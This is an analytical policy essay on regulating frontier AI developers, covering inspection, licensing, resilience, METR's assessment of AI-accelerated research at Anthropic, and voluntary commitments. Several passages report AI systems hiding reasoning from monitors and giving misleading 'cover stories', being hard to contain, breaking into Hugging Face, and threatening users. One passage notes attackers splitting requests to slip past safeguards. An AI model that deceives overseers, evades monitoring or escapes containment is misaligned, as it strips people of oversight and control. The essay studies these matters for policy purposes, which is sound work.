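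Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies, each specialising in cybersecurity, biology or some other risk and answering to the federal agency that already deals with it. These bodies would write standards and run tests, but a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or suspend a model. Dividing the work might limit the damage if one body did its job badly. It might also leave gaps, since a model that escapes its developer's control may not be any one agency's responsibility. Frazier partly anticipates this by having CAISI handle questions that do not fit one domain.

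### What the United States had adopted

By early December 2026, none of these designs had become federal law, but developers had promised to submit to some inspection. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an agreement to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies accepted voluntary standards that include independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord also covers monitoring inside the companies and oversight by their boards, but it is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence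 Accord*.

Anthropic has started working with evaluators inside the company and has adopted a 14-day version of the limit on using one model to help build the next. On the day Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. These steps may be valuable, but each company still decides what its evaluators may see and when a pause should end.

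Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by mid-September. Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

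Even without such a law, the federal government had already blocked a model that year. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to Thomas. He considers such improvised interventions a poor substitute for a regulator. They show that the United States had power over developers but lacked a regular way to decide when to use it. The European Union, which gained its enforcement powers in August, had come closer to supervised self-management than the United States had.

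### Whether inspectors can recognise good management

The main objection to all these designs is that good management may be as hard to define as good methods or results, as Coglianese and Lazer themselves concede. If nobody knows how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, it's unclear how an inspector could tell whether the developer is managing that risk well.

An inspector can easily establish that a developer has a framework, that it ran the tests it promised there, and that a named executive approved the release. It is much harder to judge whether those were the right tests, or whether the results justified the approval, because that depends on knowing what leads to catastrophes. Inspectors will therefore tend to be more confident that a developer followed its procedures than that its model is safe.

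This difficulty weakens penalties in a way that larger fines may not cure. Return to the safeguard that costs a developer $3 billion a year, and suppose that a convincing imitation, with a well-written plan and very little behind it, costs $200 million. The imitation saves the developer $2.8 billion a year but adds $1 billion to its expected losses from a catastrophe, so it comes out $1.8 billion ahead. To make the real safeguard worthwhile, inspection has to satisfy

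(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>g</sub>) × F > $1.8 billion,

where F is the penalty, r<sub>i</sub> is the chance that an imitation fails inspection, and r<sub>g</sub> is the chance that a genuine safeguard fails.

With a penalty of $8 billion, inspectors who fail half of the imitations and a tenth of the genuine safeguards add $3.2 billion to the expected cost of faking, which is more than enough to deter it. If they fail 30% of the imitations and 20% of the genuine safeguards, they add only $800 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $18 billion to deter faking. If they can't tell the two apart, no penalty is large enough. Such inspectors could look tough by failing many developers, but developers would still gain nothing from using genuine safeguards.

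Nguyen and colleagues see a related problem with testing the models themselves, because there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may become wrong once the developer changes the model. They recommend that a standards body certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of single results, and admit that the body's early findings will be provisional. Thomas also prefers rules about process, because compliance with them is easier to verify.

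This advice is sensible but does not answer the objection. Regulators examine developers' processes because tests of models are unreliable, but without reliable evidence about models they can't be sure which processes work. For example, it is easier to check that a developer monitors its model around the clock than to check that the monitoring would catch a model trying to deceive it.

A market for private auditors has a version of this problem. Frazier hopes that competition, cross-checks and public measures of performance would reveal which evaluators are too lenient. That would work for common failures, such as security holes that hackers soon exploit. But an evaluator that approved every model for ten years would probably have the same clean record on catastrophes as a strict one, and developers who could choose their evaluator would have reason to prefer the lenient one. Nguyen and colleagues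 compare evaluators paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. They propose defining "safe" without money from AI companies, and tying developers' funding of evaluation to guaranteed access so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

Defenders of inspection can claim, more modestly, that bad management is often easier to recognise than good management. An inspector doesn't need a theory of catastrophe to object when a contractor can connect a test environment to the internet by accident, when nobody reads the logs for months, or when a safety team reports to an executive whose bonus depends on the release date. In the formula, inspectors would fail nearly all of these crude imitations and hardly any genuine safeguards. Inspection could then raise the worst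 developers to an ordinary standard, even if it could not tell an ordinary developer from an excellent one.

Ordinary inspection could remove much of the risk if most of it comes from carelessness. But if careful developers following the best-known methods would still build dangerous models, inspectors would approve those models too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the more pessimistic view. He reads Amodei as assuming that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

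### Prior approval and the burden of proof

One response to weak inspection is to make developers prove that a model is safe before they may release it, or even train it. Officials will then hold back most models when the evidence is unclear, whereas inspectors who have to find fault would let most of them through.

Who bears the burden of proof matters because evidence about catastrophes will usually be unclear. Suppose that delaying a model for six months of extra safety work would cost the public $20 billion in lost benefits. If the work would reduce the model's chance of causing $10 trillion in harm by 0.5 percentage points, it would save an expected $50 billion, which is more than the delay costs. If it would reduce the chance by only 0.1 points, it would save an expected $10 billion, and the delay would not be worthwhile. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell these two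 cases apart, so the side with the burden of proof will probably lose.

Medicines are the familiar precedent for prior approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) found that the American system of drug approval fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define because other companies may adapt a model or build it into something else. The possible harms are deeply uncertain, some could spread well beyond the people who use the model, and responsibility is divided among many companies. Carpenter and Ezell still thought regulators might overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

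The biggest difference between approving drugs and approving AI models may be what a trial can show. A drug company gives its drug to some patients and not to others, and counts how many in each group recover or fall ill. An AI developer can't run a trial in which the bad outcome is a pandemic, and it would need thousands of developer-years without a catastrophe to show a low risk from its record alone. Requiring evidence as strong as a drug trial's would therefore amount to a ban. An agency could instead accept a well-argued plan and some tests of the model, but it would then find management as hard to judge as any inspector does. It would, however, have more time to ask questions and more power to act if the answers were unsatisfactory.

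Amodei's proposal falls between these extremes. He would have a qualified agency block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards, and he prefers this to limiting the computing power that developers use for research. Parekh says that this, combined with the power to stop training, would come close to requiring a licence to train. The burden of proof would then fall on developers only for the most capable models, where mistakes could do the most harm. But someone would still have to decide which safeguards match which capabilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared limits on the capability of AI systems, which developers would raise only as safeguards are proven. They do not say in their essay who would enforce the limits, and if developers did so themselves, they would be judging their own proof that the safeguards work.

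A general pause would spare officials most of these judgments. Inspectors would have to establish whether a developer was training a new frontier model. That is easier than establishing whether the training was safe, which depends on an outcome nobody can measure, although inspectors could still miss smaller projects. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI promises great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. The dispute is over his third reason. The other two would also count against delaying a model that really was too dangerous, though presumably nobody would accept that danger for the benefits.

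### Resilience, and acting on observed harm

Other writers argue that if officials can't identify dangerous models or good management by inspection, they may do better to strengthen society against harm from any source and wait for evidence of what goes wrong before regulating AI developers.

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) that rules based on risk management suit hazards that people can foresee and estimate, and that generative AI is too unpredictable for such rules. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. In the essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities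 to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Resilience has an advantage over all the inspection schemes because it doesn't require anyone to judge a developer. Faster vaccine production would help against a pandemic whichever model an attacker used, and even if there was no attacker. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would be harder to hack with any country's model, or without one. These measures would also protect people from developers beyond any regulator's reach. Officials can test many of these measures through exercises and drills, which provide feedback that developers' clean records don't.

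The argument for waiting to see harm is weaker for catastrophes, because the evidence may come too late and smaller incidents may not give warning. It is also hard to know what a resilient society would look like after a lasting loss of control over AI systems. Resilience takes time and money, so a society that relied on it would have to prepare for specific dangers before it had evidence of them. Resilience therefore supplements inspection more than it replaces it, unless inspection is worthless or diverts the money that resilience needs.

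### Whether waiting prevents the evidence from arriving

Sceptics of early regulation often ask for evidence first. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wanted rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can make that evidence harder to collect. Developers hold much of it, and they have little reason to publish what would embarrass them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that caused them, although other developers could have learned from one.

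Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing understanding with little burden.

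They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, reports on internal and independent risk assessments, records of computing power, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. California and New York have since passed laws covering several of the others. Newsom's record fits the distinction rather well, since he vetoed SB 1047 and then signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to document, publish and report information.

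A register would be among the cheapest of these measures, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how it could work. Before deploying a frontier model in a country, a developer would have to give the government confidential details of the model's size, its training data, the tests the developer had run, and the model's known capabilities and risks, but it would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would also face penalties, so the developer's customers would help to enforce the law. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for, the government could quickly suspend the registration of the other developers' models. Officials could therefore learn about a risk and stop a model even if they could not yet define what makes a model safe.

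Requiring developers to keep records of risks could also make them more careful. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about written records of dangers, because an opposing lawyer may find them. A developer that follows this advice will learn less about its own risks, and its staff will struggle to get problems fixed if they cannot write them down. If every developer had to keep such records and courts could compare them, a company that had looked carefully for risks might fare better than one that had not.

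A duty to keep records could backfire, as Coglianese and Lazer's model of a firm's decisions suggests. If thorough records can lead to a lawsuit or a ban, a developer may keep thin ones. A court could notice this if rivals had investigated more thoroughly, but all the developers might prefer shallow investigations. Hadfield's confidential register reduces this danger a little, and would work best if the penalty for hiding a problem were much harsher than the consequences of admitting one.

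Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They compare the AI debate with those over tobacco and climate change, and point out that a 2024 call for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen writers had industry ties. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because the tobacco industry was disputing data that already existed. By 1965, when a doctor told Congress to take no action without reasonably positive evidence, researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. Ozone depletion is a closer parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction gave them a reason to look for it.

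The sceptics can reply that they never opposed collecting evidence. The 2024 call for evidence-based policy, which Bommasani led, asked for a registry, model evaluations, incident reports and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in any of them. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Narayanan and others went further and recommended that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release, making developers disclose more about their safety practices and protecting independent researchers. This is close to what Casper and colleagues want. Narayanan and Kapoor had also treated reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

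Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration "practically negligible" compared with the risks. The sceptics' stronger reply is that fifteen duties add up, and that a regulator that has collected alarming documents will come under pressure to act on them. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people. That is reassuring only if officials can interpret the evidence. A thousand pages of risk assessments could make a safe model look frightening or a dangerous one look well managed, and officials who can't tell the difference may act on whichever impression is more convenient.

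People still disagree about when a government may stop a model. Under the 2024 call, a government would need strong evidence of risk before committing to strict rules. For ordinary harms, injuries or losses could eventually supply that evidence. For a catastrophe, the government would have to accept weaker evidence, such as a test showing that novices can make a pathogen with a model's help, or wait for the event itself. Supporters of early restrictions have to say what evidence would persuade them to lift a restriction, since years without a catastrophe won't settle the matter either.

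## What developers know about catastrophic risk and how they act on it

The argument for leaving safeguards to developers assumes that they know more about the risk than outsiders do and will act on what they know. Supporters of inspection usually doubt only the second assumption. The first is also open to doubt, because a developer can know a great deal about its models and still have little idea how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

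### Facts about a model and the odds of a catastrophe

Developers know many things that outsiders don't, including how their unreleased models score on tests, what data they used for training, how often their safeguards fail, and which of their staff objected to a release. The odds of a catastrophe also depend on conditions outside their companies.

Suppose N people a year try to make a pathogen with a model's help, and the model raises each person's chance of success by a small amount, u. The model then adds about N × u successful attacks a year. Trials with volunteers might narrow the developer's range for u, so that the highest plausible value is twice the lowest instead of ten times. But if the developer's range for N still spans a factor of 100, its range for the added risk shrinks only from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 200. An intelligence agency may well know more about N than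 the developer does. For loss of control over AI systems, there is no agreed list of quantities to multiply.

How much a developer needs to know about the size of a catastrophic risk depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two ways of blocking dangerous requests needs to know only which works better, and its private test results may settle that. But it needs at least a rough idea of the size of the risk to decide whether a safeguard is worth $3 billion a year, or whether to release a model at all. A developer without one has no special qualification to make that decision, however well it understands its model. The case for leaving such decisions to developers therefore depends on their knowing the odds or having a reliable way to estimate them from the facts.

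If the developer of a weak model can show that it gives attackers no useful help, it doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, because when u is zero the added risk is zero whatever N is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists this "inability" argument among the usual ways to argue that a frontier model is safe. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Both require assumptions about situations the developer hasn't tested, such as a more skilled attacker or a model that detects it isn't being monitored. What a developer knows therefore becomes a worse guide to the odds of catastrophe as its models improve.

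In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. METR was able to correct Anthropic's reasoning partly because it could test for itself whether the model had this ability.

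### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of how much more a developer knows than outsiders do. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for catastrophic risk because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix their flaws.

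A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

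METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
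| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

The developer was well ahead of outsiders on facts of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of unreleased models made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, though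 someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people at the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. Outsiders were at a disadvantage partly because they had not believed these reports.

Readers of the assessment cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and its redactions included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for them was that the information could help other developers go faster.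 That concern is serious even for people who distrust Anthropic, because publishing a faster way to train models would spread it to every rival, but it does not justify withholding the information from a government that can keep secrets.

After eleven weeks of unusual access, METR's evaluators had learned many of the facts Anthropic knew, but even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. METR wrote that much of the redacted material "had multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

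The next steps from a speed-up to the chance of a catastrophe rest even more on assumptions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) publicly works through some of them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Models improve through better methods and more computing power, and only the methods had sped up, so she inferred that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speed-up in methods. She raised this estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and warned that extrapolating the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year.

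Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. If labour counted for a third of the process instead of half, the same reasoning would give 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9. Informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff voted with emoji, gave an average of about 12 times, but METR treated them as very loose evidence. Only the doubling came from Anthropic's files. The rest of the estimate was based on assumptions that any economist could dispute without seeing those files, and Cotra had not yet addressed whether a much more capable model would do harm.

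### How Anthropic reported the acceleration

The assessment also allows a rare comparison of a developer's public and internal statements. The version of Anthropic's scaling policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

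Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the version METR read in private was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

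METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic intended as an early warning.

Anthropic's statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a poor idea of the evidence. With a standard error of 10%, an estimate of 1.97 would leave a 44% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic would have put the chance lower, because it thought its estimate was probably too high, but it had no good reason to rule out the possibility in public while admitting it in private. A sceptic would expect this kind of slip, in which a company resolves a close call in a way that avoids triggering its own rule. However, Anthropic gave METR the private version and allowed it to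 publish the comparison.

Anthropic changed its position in November. In an amended prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares to the public, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both judgments can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

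The November announcement counts in Anthropic's favour because it was an unwelcome admission for a company about to sell shares. But American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, and an outside evaluator had just published a similar conclusion. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a developer behaves under a legal duty and outside scrutiny than of how it behaves without them.

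### Employees' doubts and three dismissals

Employees see much of the private information their managers see, so their opinions are some evidence of what it implies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading "cover story" version of it. Employees at several companies said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

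Anonymous sources who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and "many" could mean a small minority. The companies also dispute that they are ignoring the problem. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe, and that the company may hold back even at a cost. It said it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

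The disagreement among Mills's sources is the most useful part of her account for understanding what developers know. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem of control, while others want companies to stop training new models. These people have access to similar facts, so secrecy can't explain the whole disagreement. The same dispute is going on in public. Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei has seen far more of the evidence than Lifland, but some of Amodei's employees may agree with Lifland.

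Employees are also one of the few sources of information from inside a company, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about that source. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

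In an open letter the day before, the researchers had denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

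Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared, which OpenAI regards as confidential. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak, particularly when the secrets include how to build or steal a dangerous model. But the effect on other employees does not depend on who was right. The three wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If staff are unsure what they may tell an invited evaluator, they will tell it less, and the evaluator may not realise what it is missing.

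### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

The second assumption, that developers act on what they know, leads to a testable prediction. If a firm keeps a safeguard only when dropping it would cost more than keeping it, the first promises it breaks should be those that are expensive to keep and hard for anyone to check.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside red-teamers. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept its promise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13%.

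The companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models. This commitment covered cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The average score was 17%, or eight points out of a possible 48, and eleven companies scored zero. Good security is expensive and outsiders can't see it, so the result seems to match what the sceptics predicted.

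The method would have produced a similar result if the companies had kept their word. Companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and a careful company might say little about its security to avoid helping thieves. Suppose half of the companies protect their model weights as promised and 30% of those publish enough to earn a point, while 5% of the others earn one by overstating what they do. A company without the point would still have a 42% chance of having kept its promise. Some of the sixteen also barely develop models of their own and have few weights to guard. The study is much stronger evidence that nobody had arranged to check the promises than that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public report on what each company has done.

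In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure how much a company promised, not whether it kept the promise, so they are not comparable with the White House scores.

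The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall. Its scores would vary a lot between parts of the frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Best of the twelve on every criterion | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

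The middle column roughly shows what the industry already knows how to do. Its values are low for risk analysis, which suggests that ignorance explains much of the poor performance there. All twelve companies scored under 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed. Ignorance is a much less plausible explanation for the low governance scores. Appointing an executive to take charge of risk requires no new science, but the median score for it was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

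This partly contradicts the prediction, because auditors and risk officers are cheap for a company of this size and outsiders can find out whether it has them. Companies may avoid them because both limit what executives can decide. The frameworks' wording also suggests this motive. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", which lets them decline to act without breaking a promise.

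### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

SaferAI's researchers also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Anthropic did give reasons for its most important change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional promise. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the steps it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should take, and committed to regular risk reports.

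Anthropic said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its tests could no longer show that a model's risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights from the best-equipped states. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

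The promise to pause was probably the most burdensome one in the policy, so its removal fits half of the prediction. The other half fits badly, because Anthropic announced the change and took the criticism. It could have left the promise in place and quietly ignored it, since outsiders could not have told whether its safeguards had fallen behind. The risk reports that replaced the promise are also easier to check, and METR found the errors in the first of them within months.

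Honest learning would explain this openness. A company that writes rules for models that do not exist yet should expect to get some of them wrong, and it would be more worrying if it never revised them. But what Anthropic says it learned weakens the case for giving developers discretion. If its tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous, then Anthropic does not know the odds of a catastrophe either, even though its framework scored highest.

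If developers revise their rules because they have learned more, they should also tighten them about as often as they loosen them, unless the first rules were too strict. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research even though no released model had, so this rule can work against the company's interests. Earlier, in August, however, it had interpreted the evidence for the same threshold in its own favour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends logging every change and the reason for it, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell whether a developer is adapting its rules or retreating from them.

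The law may have played a part too, since any company's lawyers would prefer a promise with conditions to one that a state can enforce. From January 1, 2026, California could fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and Anthropic removed its firmest promise less than two months later. Anthropic did not give the law as a reason, and there is no evidence that it was the motive.

Anthropic itself stressed competition as the explanation, which doesn't require bad faith. A developer may sincerely want to pause and still conclude that pausing alone would only let a worse developer take the lead. Other developers have reasoned similarly. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and several companies in SaferAI's study measure risk relative to competitors. If each company's standard depends on what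 the others do, one company that weakens its safeguards can give the others a reason to weaken theirs, and all of them can end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone.

If competition explains developers' conduct, they should accept expensive duties once their rivals have them too. Amodei's proposed legislation and OpenAI's call for shared limits are consistent with that, but developers risk little by supporting a law until Congress is close to passing it. They could show how far competition explains their conduct by accepting outside checks that give rivals no advantage. The record is mixed. Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks and let it publish criticism. But according to Bot Mutiny, partway through those weeks Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

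## Whether tests, incidents and near misses can stand in for catastrophes

Nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened, but people may be able to measure a proxy, something that stands in for an outcome they cannot measure. If frontier AI had a good proxy, customers could compare developers, and insurers could charge careless ones more, much as American nuclear plants with poor safety ratings pay higher premiums. A regulator could set a limit on the proxy and let developers decide how to meet it. Much of the dispute over self-regulation would then disappear.

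A good proxy for catastrophic risk meets four conditions:

- It lies on the causal path to the harm, which means it measures something that could actually lead to a catastrophe.
- It moves with the risk, rising and falling as the risk does.
- It resists gaming, so a firm can't easily improve the number without reducing the risk.
- It gets reported to somebody who can act on it.

Few measures meet all four. A written test of how to grow viruses, for instance, covers knowledge that an attacker would need. But once every new model gets full marks, the score can't rise any further, even if the risk is still rising.

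### Three safeguards and a hundred trials

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against people who want help making a pathogen. It trains the model to refuse, runs a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and has staff review suspicious accounts. Each safeguard fails one time in ten, and a catastrophe happens only if all three fail on the same attempt. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on a given attempt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

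A tester who makes a hundred attempts has a 90% chance of never seeing all three safeguards fail together. But the tester will see each safeguard fail about ten times, and can multiply the three failure rates to estimate how often they would all fail together. That estimate would probably be within a factor of three of the truth. Someone who only counted catastrophes would need about 3,700 attempts, and nearly four catastrophes, to get an equally accurate estimate. Engineers use the same kind of reasoning to estimate the odds of reactor accidents that have never happened.

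Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the wrong answer if one cause can defeat several of them. An attacker might split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces that get past the model, the filter and the staff. The table compares independent failures with two cases in which the safeguards share a weakness. In all three cases, each safeguard fails one time in ten overall.

| How the safeguards fail | Chance that all three fail | Chance that 100 trials never show all three failing |
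|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| From a shared cause in 1% of attempts, otherwise independently | About 1 in 93 | 34% |
| Always together | 1 in 10 | Less than 0.01% |

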